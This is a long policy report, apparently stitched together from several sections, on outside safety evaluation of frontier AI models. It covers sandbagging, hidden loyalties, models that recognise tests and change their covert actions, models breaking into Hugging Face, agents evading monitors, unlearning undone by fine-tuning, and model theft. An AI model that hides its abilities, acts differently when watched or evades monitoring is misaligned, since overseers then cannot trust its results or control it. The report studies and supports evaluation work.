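Snowden's supporters argue instead that he exposed surveillance the public had a right to know about. The first Guardian story described a secret court order that required the telephone company Verizon to give the NSA records of millions of Americans' calls. At a public hearing in March 2013, Senator Ron Wyden had asked James Clapper, the Director of National Intelligence, whether the NSA collected any type of data on millions of Americans. Clapper replied, "No, sir." Wyden knew the answer was wrong but could not say so because the programme was classified.

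In May 2015 a federal appeals court in New York ruled that the Patriot Act did not authorise the programme. A few weeks later Congress ended the NSA's bulk storage of the records, a change that NBC News' *House Committee* attributes to Snowden's disclosures. This is strong evidence that the secrecy did harm. The government had been running a programme that a court found unlawful, and public debate persuaded legislators to stop it.

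The House Intelligence Committee said that the vast majority of the documents Snowden took had nothing to do with Americans' privacy and concerned military and intelligence activities. It found that he had never reported concerns about surveillance to an inspector general or to Congress, although he says he told more than ten officials. It also noted that his mass downloads began eight months before Clapper's testimony, which Snowden has called his "breaking point". The Pentagon examined all 1.5 million documents as a precaution and identified 13 high-risk issues, but nobody has shown publicly how much of the material foreign governments obtained.

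The committee is right that Snowden took too much, because the public needed only a small number of documents to learn about the telephone programme, and that does not justify taking more than a million others. Its defence of the official channels is less convincing. It argued that Snowden could have come to it anonymously and that a Defense Department regulation protected contractors who reported wrongdoing, but it also acknowledged that the law for intelligence whistleblowers did not explicitly prohibit reprisals. More importantly, the committee oversaw the NSA and a secret court had approved the programme, so a complaint would have gone to people bound by the same secrecy as Wyden. They could have pressed the agency in private, but could not have told the public.

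## What evaluators miss when they can only query a model

When Jane, the FBI analyst, found nothing about Khalid al-Mihdhar's visa in June 2001, she could not tell whether no reports existed or the CIA had not shared them. Outside evaluators have the same problem when they can only send prompts to an AI model and read the answers. A harmless answer may mean that the model lacks a dangerous ability, or that the evaluators had no way to bring it out. The AI case is worse in one respect, because the CIA had the visa in its files, while a developer may not know everything its model can do. Limiting outsiders' access can therefore leave the developer ignorant too.

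*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) calls this black-box access typical of most current third-party evaluations. Stephen Casper, a computer scientist at MIT, and his colleagues argued in 2024 that it was too little for a rigorous audit. Charnock and colleagues, including Casper, took up the argument in January 2026 when they proposed the three access levels. They expect deeper access to reduce both missed dangers and false alarms, but they did not measure either effect. Separate experiments strongly support letting evaluators train a model further, but provide weaker support for letting them inspect its internals.

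### Hazardous knowledge that comes back

There are far more possible prompts of twenty word fragments than particles in the observable universe. Testers can try only a tiny fraction of them, so the worst answer they find shows that the model can be at least that harmful, but the model may do worse on prompts they didn't try.

Che, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, measured how much testers can miss when they can only query a model. They used eight "unlearning" methods to train copies of Llama 3 8B, a small open model from Meta, to forget biology that could help someone make a weapon. Then they tried to recover the knowledge. Five of their attacks searched for prompts that would work, and six altered the model's internal states or its weights, for example through a little further training. The table gives scores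 on a multiple-choice test of hazardous biology, where guessing would earn about 25 per cent.

| Version of the model | Before any attack | After the best prompt attack | After the best attack that changed the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 70% | 75% | 71% |
| Unlearning by "representation rerouting" | 26% | 28% | 66% |
| Unlearning by "erasure of language memory" | 24% | 38% | 71% |
| Unlearning by "tamper attack resistance" | 28% | 29% | 36% |

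A tester limited to prompts would have concluded that representation rerouting had removed the knowledge, when nearly all of it was still there. Che and colleagues could undo the best unlearning methods within 16 steps of further training. Only the last method in the table held up, and it impaired the model's fluency. Some of the further training used biology papers, which might have taught the model the material again, although 16 steps is very little training.

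These results matter most for models whose weights are public or stolen, since anyone with the weights can train the model further. They also matter for closed models, because further training usually recovered more than the best prompts did, and so gives evaluators a cautious estimate of what an undiscovered prompt might extract.

### Abilities a model holds back

A model might also do badly on a test because it is sandbagging, or underperforming on purpose. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes a contest that researchers from Britain's AISI, Anthropic and the research group FAR.AI ran to find out whether evaluators could detect this. A "red team" prepared five versions of a Meta model. Two did badly on certain tests unless the prompt contained a password, and the other three did not sandbag. The red team also gave some of the models odd habits,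 such as using too many double negatives, to mislead the evaluators.

A "blue team" then had 160 person-hours to identify the sandbaggers. It could read transcripts, vary the prompts and use probes, which are simple detectors for signs of deception in a model's internal activity. It classified one of the five models correctly, missing a sandbagger and wrongly labeling all three honest models as sandbaggers. After another 80 hours, with permission to train the models on up to 16 worked examples, it classified two correctly.

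The blue team's two out of five is still worse than chance, but training on a single correct example was enough to bring out the full ability of every sandbagging model. The same training sometimes improved honest models as well, so the team still struggled to tell which models were sandbagging. An evaluator who wants to know whether a model can help build a weapon does not need to prove deception, though, and can use the model's score after training.

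The experiment provides less evidence about the value of seeing a model's internals, because the blue team had its probes from the start. The probes correctly flagged one sandbagger but also raised false alarms. The training result is also limited, because models that respond to a password may be easier to unlock than a model that hides its abilities for its own reasons. The study was also small, covering one blue team and ten models, including those from a practice round.

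In both experiments, the biggest gains came from further training on the evaluator's own data. Evaluators can do this with AL2, the middle access level, so they do not need full white-box access.

### Hidden loyalties

Evaluators also look for harmful aims, and the evidence on whether queries can reveal them is mixed. *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (2026) describes models trained to secretly favour one party. Neither fixed prompts nor an automated auditor that holds long conversations could find the loyalty until the auditors knew whom the model served. Auditing without that knowledge is much like searching a database without knowing the suspect's name. The models were fairly small, and some models without the loyalty training also gave loyal-looking answers, which made the comparison noisier.

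In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) compared types of access more directly. They planted one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery or secret geopolitical loyalties, in each of 56 models, and trained the models not to confess. An AI agent then investigated each model with different sets of tools and made ten guesses at the behaviour. It succeeded in 35.5 per cent of runs with ordinary chat and 58 per cent with the best tool. This was a black-box tool, in which a second AI system wrote many varied openings and the model under test continued them as plain text.

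Tools for examining the models' internals helped less. They improved the agent's average results from 40.2 to 46.9 per cent on some models trained with documents describing the behaviour, but made almost no difference on models trained with example conversations. One tool, which pushed the model's internal state towards honesty, reduced the overall success rate to 22.3 per cent.

This is the best evidence against the claim that white-box access always makes for better audits. But the agent often failed to use good evidence its tools had found, so a more capable investigator might have gained more from the internals. The three best tools also went beyond a chat window, letting the agent, for instance, write the start of the model's reply or make the model produce the user's next message. Developers could offer evaluators these options without revealing anything about a model's internals.

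### Models that recognise a test

The hardest problem for black-box testing is that a model may recognise a test and behave differently because of it. Researchers call the ability to tell tests from real use "evaluation awareness". *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) measured it in 12 models by showing each one several hundred transcripts and asking which came from tests and which from real use. A model's score is the probability that it rates a randomly chosen test as more test-like than a randomly chosen real conversation, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and the newest model from each of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google scored higher than its predecessors.

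A model that can spot a test when asked may not think about it unprompted, or may do so without behaving differently. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) therefore examines separately whether models can tell tests from deployment and whether they tend to do so.

Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (May 2026) offers some evidence that models behave differently when they recognise a test. In a joint project with OpenAI, Apollo edited the written reasoning of OpenAI's o3 model. When the researchers removed passages in which the model considered that it might be in a test, its rate of covert actions rose from 13.2 to 24.2 per cent. When they inserted such passages, the rate fell from 24.5 to 18.6 per cent. Similarly, when Anthropic damped the internal signals associated with recognising a test in two of its models, some kinds of misbehaviour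 became more common.

Apollo goes too far in concluding that evaluators must assume models always recognize tests and that this always affects black-box results. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites work by Knecht and colleagues, who found that reasoning models behave much the same whether or not they remark on being tested. The effect of recognition probably varies between models and tests, but evaluators can measure it directly only by changing the model's reasoning or internal state. Standard black-box access allows neither, so evaluators need deeper access even to show that recognition made no difference.

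Evaluators with black-box access can sometimes read a model's written reasoning, which can reveal that it suspects a test, but a model does not always write its suspicions down. Anthropic found that its Claude Mythos Preview model stated that it was in a test in 0.8 per cent of cases, while probes of its internals found unstated recognition in 6.5 per cent. Another Anthropic study that Apollo cites put unstated recognition at 16 per cent. *Representational Depth of Evaluation Awareness Shifts With Scale in Open-Weight Language Models* (2026) reports that, in 11 open models, the internal signals of recognition were generally stronger than the models' answers suggested. In one of them, the signal was strong although the model's answers were no better than guesses. Written reasoning may also be getting less useful, since OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra was harder to monitor than the earlier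 GPT-5.6 Sol.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, published in September, shows what a developer can learn from a model's internal activity, which its researchers translated into English with a specialised tool. In one simulation, the model supported an emotionally dependent user well over many simulated months. Nothing in the conversation mentioned testing, yet the translations described it as a scored exercise. In other cases the model seemed to regard a scenario as fake and went along with a harmful request, so recognising a test can make a model look worse as well as better. The translations come from another trained model and could be wrong. Anthropic did not regard any of these cases as a sign of serious misalignment, but an outsider with only the transcripts could not have checked that judgement.

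*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* reports, citing a 2026 Anthropic document, that an outside evaluator declined to give an assessment of a model's alignment because the model seemed to recognise the test.

Apollo wants three changes:

- Evaluators should at least be able to read the model's raw reasoning and intermediate activations, train it further, use its tools and test versions with fewer safeguards.
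- A developer that suppresses test recognition in its own safety tests should offer outsiders a version of the model with the same suppression.
- Outsiders should get whatever kinds of access the developer's own testers relied on, unless the developer can show that they don't need it.

### The access evaluators received

In November 2025, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the risks of AI, compiled details of outside testing at each company, partly from the companies' answers to a survey. The table's testing time for Anthropic comes from Charnock and colleagues.

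| Developer and model | Versions outsiders tested | Longest test | Publishing the results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Pre-release versions | About a week | After company review |
| OpenAI, GPT-5 | Filters off; no safety training | Two to three weeks | After company review, but freely for tests of the released model |
| Google DeepMind, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Filters off | Three to five weeks | Not stated; company staff wrote the reports |
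| xAI, Grok 4 | No safety training | More than five weeks | After company review |
| Z.ai, GLM-4.6 | No safety training | Not stated | Freely after release |

The institute found no mention of outside testing for Meta's Llama 4 or for the models it examined from the Chinese companies DeepSeek and Alibaba. One weakness of black-box tests is that a refusal can look like inability. Several developers had addressed this by removing safeguards for evaluators, but none of them reported letting outsiders see a model's internals.

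Testing time had not clearly improved by September 2026. For Mythos 5.1, METR had ten business days of access with visible reasoning, half of what the EU's code of practice considers appropriate for most evaluations. Anthropic also gave METR scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with a staff member. METR based its findings mainly on this material and called its assessment preliminary. Such information can make up for a short test, but it comes from the company being assessed.

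Outsiders may also test a model too late. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that outside testing of GPT-5 finished after the company had deployed it widely among its own staff. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo, argued that evaluators should test models during training because a capable misaligned model could do harm before its release. Axios quoted him in July 2026, a week after OpenAI's models broke into the AI company Hugging Face during safety testing.

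Evaluators may not be free to publish what they find. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) reproduces parts of its contracts with evaluators. The contracts make the outputs of unreleased models confidential, including work that evaluators create with them, and require OpenAI's written approval before publication. OpenAI says that it reviews drafts for confidentiality and accuracy, and that payment never depends on the results. METR, Apollo and Irregular have all published reports after such a review. Still, an evaluator who found a serious danger before release could not warn the public without OpenAI's permission, unless a law or court order required disclosure.

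### What the law requires

The European Union has the most detailed rules. Its code of practice, which developers can sign to show compliance with the EU's AI Act, requires signatories to have independent outsiders assess their models for systemic risks. Signatories are exempt if the model is comparable to one already proven safe, or if they cannot find qualified evaluators after reasonable efforts.

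The code requires "appropriate" access, which Charnock and colleagues say could mean best practice, the state of the art or something more innovative. Best practice depends on what companies already do, so if they all offer only black-box access, that remains the standard. The code gives activations and other internals as examples of adequate access, but it is unclear who is entitled to them. The Future of Life Institute's summary applies the list to outside evaluators, while Apollo describes it as the standard for a developer's in-house team. Apollo suggests that officials issue guidelines on what counts as state of the art.

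California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework that covers their use of third parties to assess catastrophic risks. When they release a new frontier model, they must also report how much outside evaluators were involved, but the law does not require them to give any evaluator access.

Illinois' SB 315 goes further by providing for a yearly outside audit. The audit could show whether a company follows its own procedures, but it cannot replace testing each model before release. Anthropic alone released at least five between February and November 2026.

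Elsewhere, including in Britain, evaluators mostly depend on voluntary agreements with developers. Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, told Axios that as a result "you have to stay on their good side". He thought this dependence led to short tests and limited access.

### Developers' reasons for refusing

OpenAI says that it gives evaluators deeper access when their work requires it, and that such access needs strict security. The main fear is theft, but developers can offer deeper access while keeping the weights on their own servers.

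The fear of theft is also a weak reason to refuse further training, because developers have sold that service. Customers of Microsoft's cloud could train OpenAI's GPT-4o on their own data. Evaluators want to train unreleased models on unfiltered data, which is riskier because the resulting model could help with any request. But OpenAI, xAI and Z.ai already let evaluators use models without safety training.

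Refusing access to a model's internals is easier to defend, because such access carries the greatest risk of theft and *AuditBench* suggests that the tools for using it are still immature. That defence fails when a developer cites its own examination of the internals as evidence that a model is safe, as Anthropic did with Mythos 5.1, because outsiders then need some way to check the claim. They may not need direct access to the internals to do so. A developer could supply a version of the model with its ability to recognise tests suppressed, as Apollo proposes, and evaluators could query it like any other model.

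Evaluators who work for several developers might also carry know-how from one to another, even by accident. Confidentiality agreements only partly prevent this, since people cannot choose to forget what they have learned. This risk is a good reason to limit what developers tell evaluators about training methods, but evaluators do not need to know those methods to train a model on their own examples.

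Developers also point out that supervising evaluators takes up staff time, that a long test can delay a release, and that the model may change while outsiders are still testing it. Yet xAI, which is under the same competitive pressure as the others, gave its evaluators more than five weeks. Some experiments need more computing power than outsiders have. When OpenAI trained its open model gpt-oss to be as dangerous as possible, it asked outsiders to review its methods rather than repeat the work, and it changed the training in response. That is a sensible substitute for very expensive experiments, but the reviewers could judge only the experiments OpenAI had chosen to run.

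In all of these cases the developer decides how much access an evaluator needs, the kind of arrangement the WMD Commission objected to among intelligence agencies. When an analyst is refused a report under Directive 501, the dispute can go to the Director of National Intelligence, but evaluators working under voluntary agreements have no comparable right of appeal.

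## LLaMA and Claude Mythos Preview: restricted models that reached outsiders

Developers who limit evaluators' access mostly fear theft, and two cases help show how serious that risk is. In February 2023 Meta sent the weights of its language model LLaMA to approved researchers, and someone soon posted them on the public internet. In April 2026 a few members of a private group on the chat service Discord began using Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had offered only to selected organisations. Meta could never get its copies back, but Anthropic had given its partners only a connection to a model it still controlled, so it could cut the intruders off once it knew about them.

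### LLaMA: copies beyond recall

Meta was still developing LLaMA when it sent the model to outside researchers for safety and security work, according to a RUSI study by Hurel and colleagues. The full model, including its weights, then leaked on BitTorrent, a file-sharing system in which people who download a file also pass pieces of it to others, so Meta could not remove the model by shutting down one server.

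US senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley wrote to Meta's chief executive about the leak that June. They objected that the company had released LLaMA without restricting access to the underlying data, software and model. Meta had chosen who received the files but did not control what those people did with them. SIPRNet had a similar weakness when Manning copied files from it.

The RUSI study classifies the leak as "accidental exposure", a category for errors with no adversary, and blames human and technical mistakes made worse by poor protection. That describes Meta's part, but someone had to choose to put the complete model on BitTorrent. That person was probably closer to an insider like Manning than to someone who exposed the model by mistake.

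It is less clear how much harm the leak did. Meta later published the weights of newer models, including Llama 3, so it evidently came to accept that outsiders would have copies. LLaMA was also far weaker than the models that developers restrict today. The case is good evidence of how quickly a developer can lose control of weights it has sent out, but little can be inferred from it about what would happen if a much more dangerous model escaped the same way.

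### Mythos: an intruder on the line

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 but withheld it from general release because it was unusually good at finding and exploiting flaws in software. In tests it had found thousands of previously unknown flaws across every major operating system and web browser, according to The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic's restricted Mythos AI model*. Under a programme called Project Glasswing, Anthropic gave access to companies such as Apple, Google and Microsoft, and about 40 other organisations, so they could fix their systems before attackers had similar tools.

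Two weeks later, Bloomberg's *Anthropic's Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026) reported that a handful of outsiders had been using the model since the day it was announced. The story relied on one person, who asked not to be named for fear of reprisal, and on documentation the reporters had seen. According to this person, a member of the group worked for one of Anthropic's contractors and already had some access through that job. The group combined that access with information from an earlier data breach at Mercor, an AI training start-up, to work out where to find the model.

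Anthropic confirmed much less than this:

| Claim | What supports it |
|---|---|
| Outsiders used Mythos Preview | Screenshots and a live demonstration for reporters; Anthropic said only that it was investigating a report |
| They came in through a contractor | The unnamed source; Anthropic said the report concerned a "third-party vendor" environment |
| They had used the model regularly since 7 April | The unnamed source |
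| They avoided cyberattacks | The unnamed source |
| They could also reach other unreleased Anthropic models | The unnamed source |
| Anthropic's own systems were unaffected | Anthropic, which said it had no evidence to the contrary |

The live demonstration makes it hard to doubt that the group had access. Of the claims in the table without such support, the one about other unreleased models is the most serious, and people who collect inside information about AI companies have some reason to exaggerate their access.

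The contractor was a vendor to Anthropic, and none of the coverage presents it as an independent safety evaluator like METR or Apollo. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic investigates unauthorized access to restricted Claude Mythos AI model* (2026) does say that it "evaluates Anthropic models", but that could also mean the routine work of rating and checking a model's answers, which companies pay contractors to do. Bloomberg, as quoted by Slashdot, called it only "a third-party contractor for Anthropic". The leak therefore shows that outsiders' log-ins are a weak point, but not that safety evaluators are careless with theirs.

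Evaluators are a small part of the problem. David Lindner, the security chief at the software company Contrast Security, thought that thousands of people at the Glasswing companies probably had access to Mythos. *A group of users leaked Anthropic's AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) quotes him as saying the leak "was bound to happen". Lindner also claimed that China must already have got in, but his only evidence was how easily a Discord group had done so. His point about numbers is stronger, because Anthropic chose a few dozen organisations and each then had to decide which of its staff could use the model.

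The Next Web blamed a gap between Anthropic's controls on its own systems and those at a vendor that held log-ins. The State Department and the Pentagon had left a similar gap around the diplomatic cables because each expected the other to check who was reading them.

On 23 April Quiroz-Gutierrez wrote that the group reportedly still had access. Later that month, according to the technology news site VKTR, Anthropic had not confirmed whether it had revoked the access or whether anyone in the group had used the model's offensive abilities. There appears to be no public account of when or how the group's access ended.

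### A copy and a connection

When customers or evaluators use a model through an interface, the model stays on machines that the developer controls, directly or through a supplier. The developer can therefore log or refuse any prompt, limit how many each user sends, and close accounts. It can also fix a weakness in the safeguards for all users at once.

Someone with a copy of the weights escapes all of these controls and can also change the model. Hurel and colleagues give the example of WormGPT, a tool for criminals built on GPT-J 6B, an openly published model. Its creator claimed to have trained it further on data about malicious software. Che and colleagues found that a few steps of further training can restore dangerous knowledge that a developer has tried to remove.

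Controls on an interface work only if someone operates them. If the unnamed source was right, the Discord group used Mythos for two weeks before Bloomberg's story appeared. *Unauthorized Users Have Already Gained Access to Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), from the security advisory firm IANS, quotes Jake Williams, one of the firm's experts, as saying that if Mythos were as dangerous as Anthropic's marketing implied, the lack of first-class anomaly detection would be "wildly irresponsible".

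Detection may have been harder than Williams suggests, because the group reportedly avoided offensive tasks so that nobody would notice it. The Decoder's *Unauthorized users breach Anthropic's restricted Mythos AI model* described the uses as harmless. An intruder who uses a contractor's access and asks for ordinary things looks much like the contractor, just as Snowden's copying looked like an administrator's normal work. But Anthropic could have run a need-to-know check on whether a vendor's account had any reason to use this particular model, and that check would not have depended on what the group typed.

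Closing an account also doesn't take back the answers a user has already received. If the Discord group had asked Mythos for a working attack on a popular web browser, it could have kept the attack after losing access to the model. Two weeks of access to a very capable model could therefore do lasting damage even if its weights never leaked.

Even so, the ability to cut off access matters a great deal. A news digest, *GLM-5.2 passes the frontier vibe check* (2026), relays a WIRED report from June that the US government ordered Anthropic to end a South Korean company's access to Mythos over alleged ties to China, which the company denied. Further orders soon forced Anthropic to take Mythos and another model, Fable 5, offline altogether. If this second-hand account is right, Anthropic could withdraw a model that dozens of organisations had been using, which Meta could not have done with LLaMA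 in 2023.

The same control creates a problem for evaluators. A developer that logs every prompt can read the evaluator's test questions and could train the next model to answer them well. It can also slow the evaluator down or cut off its access. An evaluator with its own copy of the weights would not depend on the developer in this way, but that copy could leak, as LLaMA's weights did.

### Seven ways that access can go wrong

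The RUSI study tries to map these dangers so that developers can match precautions to the access they give. It identifies seven risks and illustrates each with a real incident:

| Risk | What happens | Example in the study |
|---|---|---|
| Model theft | Someone gets a working copy, by taking the weights or by training an imitation on the model's answers | OpenAI's statement in 2025 that DeepSeek may have imitated its models |
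| Capability reconstruction | Someone learns enough about how the developer built the model to build a similar one | US charges against a former Google employee over stolen secrets about AI data centres |
| Model manipulation | Someone alters the model, for instance by planting a hidden trigger or removing its safeguards | WormGPT |
| Jailbreak or safety bypass | Someone gets round the safeguards without altering the model | EchoLeak, in which instructions hidden in an email could make Microsoft's Copilot leak private files |
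| Credential compromise | Someone obtains an authorised user's log-in | The theft of digital keys from a chatbot supplier, which opened its customers' data |
| Accidental exposure | A mistake or poor protection reveals sensitive material | LLaMA |
| Access persistence | Access continues after the authorised period ends | A contractor's unprotected folder of guidance for training Anthropic's models |

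The study treats an eighth item, "weaponisation", as an outcome. A criminal who uses a model to write ransomware may have gained access by any of these routes or by buying a subscription.

Some of the study's examples fit poorly. The unprotected folder was exposed accidentally, and the study found no evidence of malicious use. The study also states that its examples do not necessarily involve evaluators. It presents a good deal of evidence that AI companies and their suppliers leak, but cites no clear case of a professional safety evaluator stealing a model. That is mildly reassuring, although companies rarely publish such incidents and few evaluators have yet had access to anything worth stealing.

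The study then rates most combinations of risk and type of access in a large matrix. "High" means that the access is a primary mechanism for the attack, which would be much harder without it. "Medium" means that the access helps meaningfully, and "low" means that it contributes only indirectly. The ratings are meant to be indicative and draw on published research and discussions with 39 experts.

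**Letting evaluators send prompts carries a medium risk of model theft.** An evaluator who can only send prompts cannot copy the weights, but they can collect a very large number of answers and train another model to imitate them. This technique, called distillation, produces a cheaper approximation of the original. Any paying customer can attempt it once a model is on sale, so an evaluator's account adds serious risk mainly before release or when the evaluator can see more than customers can, such as the model's raw reasoning.

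The risk of model theft from reading the internals is rated high. Anyone who can read the weights can copy them exactly, as happened with LLaMA. But the rating covers too much, because the study's category of "internals" includes both the weights and the activations, and an evaluator can inspect activations without holding the weights. The rating is right for an evaluator who holds the files but probably too severe for one who works through a controlled connection.

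Seeing training data is rated high for capability reconstruction. The study counts the developer's methods, data pipelines and alignment techniques as "the blueprint". A rival who has them can train its own model without the weights, so even perfect protection of the weights would not lower this rating.

The Mythos breach belongs in a different cell of the matrix, the one that pairs prompt access with credential compromise. The study rates this threat medium and mentions evaluators' log-ins being leaked or carelessly shared. It came out in May 2026, a month after the breach, but does not use Mythos as an example. The matrix is less convincing on access that outlasts its purpose. The study concludes that this problem amplifies threats across every type of access, yet marks it "N/A" for people who can read a model's internals, where a forgotten log-in could be especially harmful.

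Its proposed controls, which would be familiar to an intelligence officer, include need-to-know approval, personnel screening, log reviews and log-ins that expire automatically. A "no-export environment", which lets people use files without taking them away, would have prevented a leak like LLaMA's. Automatic expiry would not have stopped the Mythos group if the contractor's job was still running, and neither would a password check, since a member of the group had a valid log-in. Monitoring for unusual use and limiting which models each account could reach would have been more likely to stop the group.

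### Testing inside protected hardware

*Securing deep third-party frontier AI evaluations*, a proposal at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), describes a three-layer design meant to give evaluators a close view of a model without letting them take it.

The bottom layer is confidential computing, in which special processors keep data encrypted while it is outside a protected area, called an enclave. The machine's operator cannot read what is inside the enclave. The hardware can also produce a signed record of the software it has loaded. The developer releases the key to its weights only if that record matches software both sides have approved.

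Above this is a fixed "Evaluation Instrumentation Interface", through which the evaluator can request certain measurements of the model's internals but not the raw weights. The top layer is an egress control, which checks and limits whatever leaves the enclave. The proposal also offers three ways to divide responsibility for running the system, in the hope that more developers will find one they can trust.

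Parts of this already work. In an early trial, OpenMined, an organisation that builds privacy tools, placed a model supplied by Anthropic and a set of biology questions from Britain's AI Security Institute in an enclave, where each side could approve or refuse every computation. *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies* (2025) reports that the test ran in under two hours. The trial put no secrets at risk, because the model was GPT-2, which is old, tiny and available for anyone to download, and the questions were also public.

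*Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) describes a test that Google ran in August 2026 on one of its Gemini Flash Lite models, with partners including OpenMined and Singapore's AI Safety Institute. The evaluators could not see the weights, and Google could not see the test questions, which solves the problem of the developer reading the evaluator's prompts. But the evaluators gave the model benchmark questions, so the pilot did not test whether outsiders could safely examine the model's internals.

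The best evidence on internals comes from Pour Demain, a Brussels think tank that has drawn up a design much like the ICML one. McCann-Sayles and Verma (2026), in *Auditing a frontier model without seeing its weights*, report that Pour Demain ran GLM-5.1, an open model with about 744 billion parameters, in an enclave with inspection software from Britain's institute. The protection slowed the work by 33 to 38 per cent, while the usual slowdown is 5 to 7 per cent. McCann-Sayles and Verma work for Tinfoil, the company that supplied the enclave, but they explain the extra delay in detail. To record the activations, the software has to stop the graphics chips from replaying a long sequence of operations on a single instruction, so the main processor sends many separate instructions and the system has to encrypt each one.

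Most of the slowdown comes from the slower mode and the inspection software, which evaluators would need even if the developer trusted them completely. In one set of timings, a job that normally took 0.45 seconds took 1.57 seconds in the slower mode with the inspection software running, and 2.17 seconds once the enclave was switched on as well.

The ICML proposal says that the underlying hardware is ready for use, but that developers and evaluators still have to build and test its instrumentation interface. Whoever designs that interface must also decide in advance what evaluators will want to measure, and an evaluator who notices something strange may want a measurement the designer didn't anticipate. The WMD Commission raised much the same objection to the need-to-know principle.

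The list may also leave out the most useful tool, further training, which did more than any other kind of access to bring out hidden abilities in the experiments on sandbagging and unlearning. McCann-Sayles and Verma say that Pour Demain's design lets evaluators record and alter activations, see which parts of the network handle a question, and measure how the answer responds to small changes in the input, but they do not mention further training. An enclave could in principle allow it, as long as the altered model never leaves.

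Developers must also agree to use the system, and getting their agreement takes time. *Double Blind Evals* (2026), which describes the evaluation of a proprietary model in this kind of enclave, says the main bottleneck is now work done by people, namely legal agreements and code review. It adds that the largest models will need many protected machines working together. Legal negotiations could use up much of a test that lasts only a week or two, unless the two sides settle the terms long before the model is ready.

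The technology also does not remove the need for trust. Outsiders can read the source code of the system Google uses, but *Double Blind Evals* notes that they cannot independently reproduce each finished build, because that requires private signing keys. In the August pilot, Google's own cloud kept the evaluators' questions from Google. The hardware's record lets evaluators confirm which weights they are testing, but they also need to know that the developer has released the same weights to the public.

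*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) finds a gap between the secure auditing systems that are possible and those in place. It accepts that some trade-offs between scrutiny, security and efficiency remain. The small pilot facility suggested in the proposal seems the right next step, because argument alone can't show how often a fixed interface hinders a real investigation.

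### What a limit on outgoing data can protect

The egress control matters most if every other safeguard fails and an evaluator, or someone using an evaluator's log-in, finds a way to read the weights. A simple version caps how much data may leave each day, so the time a thief needs is the size of the weights divided by the daily limit.

Suppose a model has a trillion parameters and each takes up one byte, so the weights fill 1,000 gigabytes. At a limit of one gigabyte a day, a thief would need at least 1,000 days, or more than two and a half years, to take them all. During a test of 20 business days, or about four calendar weeks, the thief could remove 28 gigabytes, less than 3 per cent of the model. The developer would probably have replaced the model several times before the thief finished, and logs showing someone taking the maximum every day would be hard to miss.

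These figures are illustrative, and a thief could take the weights faster. Compressing each parameter to half a byte would cut the time to 500 days. If ten evaluators each had their own allowance, a thief who controlled all ten accounts could take the uncompressed weights in 100 days. The cap therefore has to cover the whole system, including error logs and any other files that leave it.

A cap also protects the exact weights much better than it prevents imitation. One gigabyte holds about 170 million words of English, so a thief could still take an enormous collection of the model's answers for distillation. Written answers would need a far lower limit.

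Evaluators studying internals have the opposite difficulty, because activations are bulky. A network with 100 layers, each producing 10,000 two-byte numbers for every word fragment it reads, would generate two megabytes per fragment. The day's allowance would run out after 500 fragments, about a page of text. Evaluators would have to analyse the activations inside the enclave and take out only the results. This is safer for the developer, but the analysis software must then be inside too, and both sides have to approve it.

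The same limit gives very different protection to different secrets:

| Secret | Approximate size | Time to remove at one gigabyte a day |
|---|---|---|
| Weights of a trillion-parameter model | 1,000 gigabytes | 1,000 days |
| Weights of GLM-5.1, at one byte per parameter | 744 gigabytes | 744 days |
| The cables that Manning copied | 1.6 gigabytes | Less than two days |
| A training method that fits on one page | 3 kilobytes | About a quarter of a second |

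The last line shows a case where the cap on outgoing data doesn't work. A page of text has about 3,000 characters. To make it as slow to steal as the weights, the developer would have to limit outgoing data to three characters a day, which would stop the evaluators from ever sending out their findings. A filter that looked for the method would not help much either, because a thief could reword the method, scatter it through an innocent report, or memorise it.

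The only reliable way to protect such a method from evaluators is to deny them access to it, using the compartments that RAND recommends for such secrets. Withholding it seldom weakens a test, but becomes harder when evaluators work inside the company, because on-site controls that keep files in the building cannot stop people from remembering a conversation.

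## Evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI, 2026

Twice in 2026, outside evaluators worked in a leading AI company's offices and examined its internal systems. A researcher from METR spent three weeks at Anthropic in March. In July and August, three investigators spent six days at OpenAI after its models broke into Hugging Face. Both visits led to findings that nobody could have made by querying a model, but each covered only a small part of what the company does. Anthropic and OpenAI have since agreed to host longer assessments, on different terms.

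These were embedded assessments, in which outsiders work inside the developer with access like an employee's. They are particularly well suited to assessing the risks that arise when developers use their newest models as agents, which write code and run experiments largely on their own, often before any customer has seen the model. Whether that is safe depends on what the agents can reach inside the company and whether anyone would notice one misbehaving. An evaluator who only sends prompts from outside can't find out either of these things.

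### Three weeks at Anthropic

METR researcher David Rein tried to defeat some of the systems that Anthropic uses to monitor its agents and restrict what they can do. According to METR (2026), Anthropic gave him substantial access to these systems, and its staff answered his questions throughout. He found several weaknesses that were new to the company, including ways for an agent to avoid or mislead the monitoring. Anthropic fixed one of the weaknesses within a day. METR judged that none of them severely undermined the main claims in Anthropic's published report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6.

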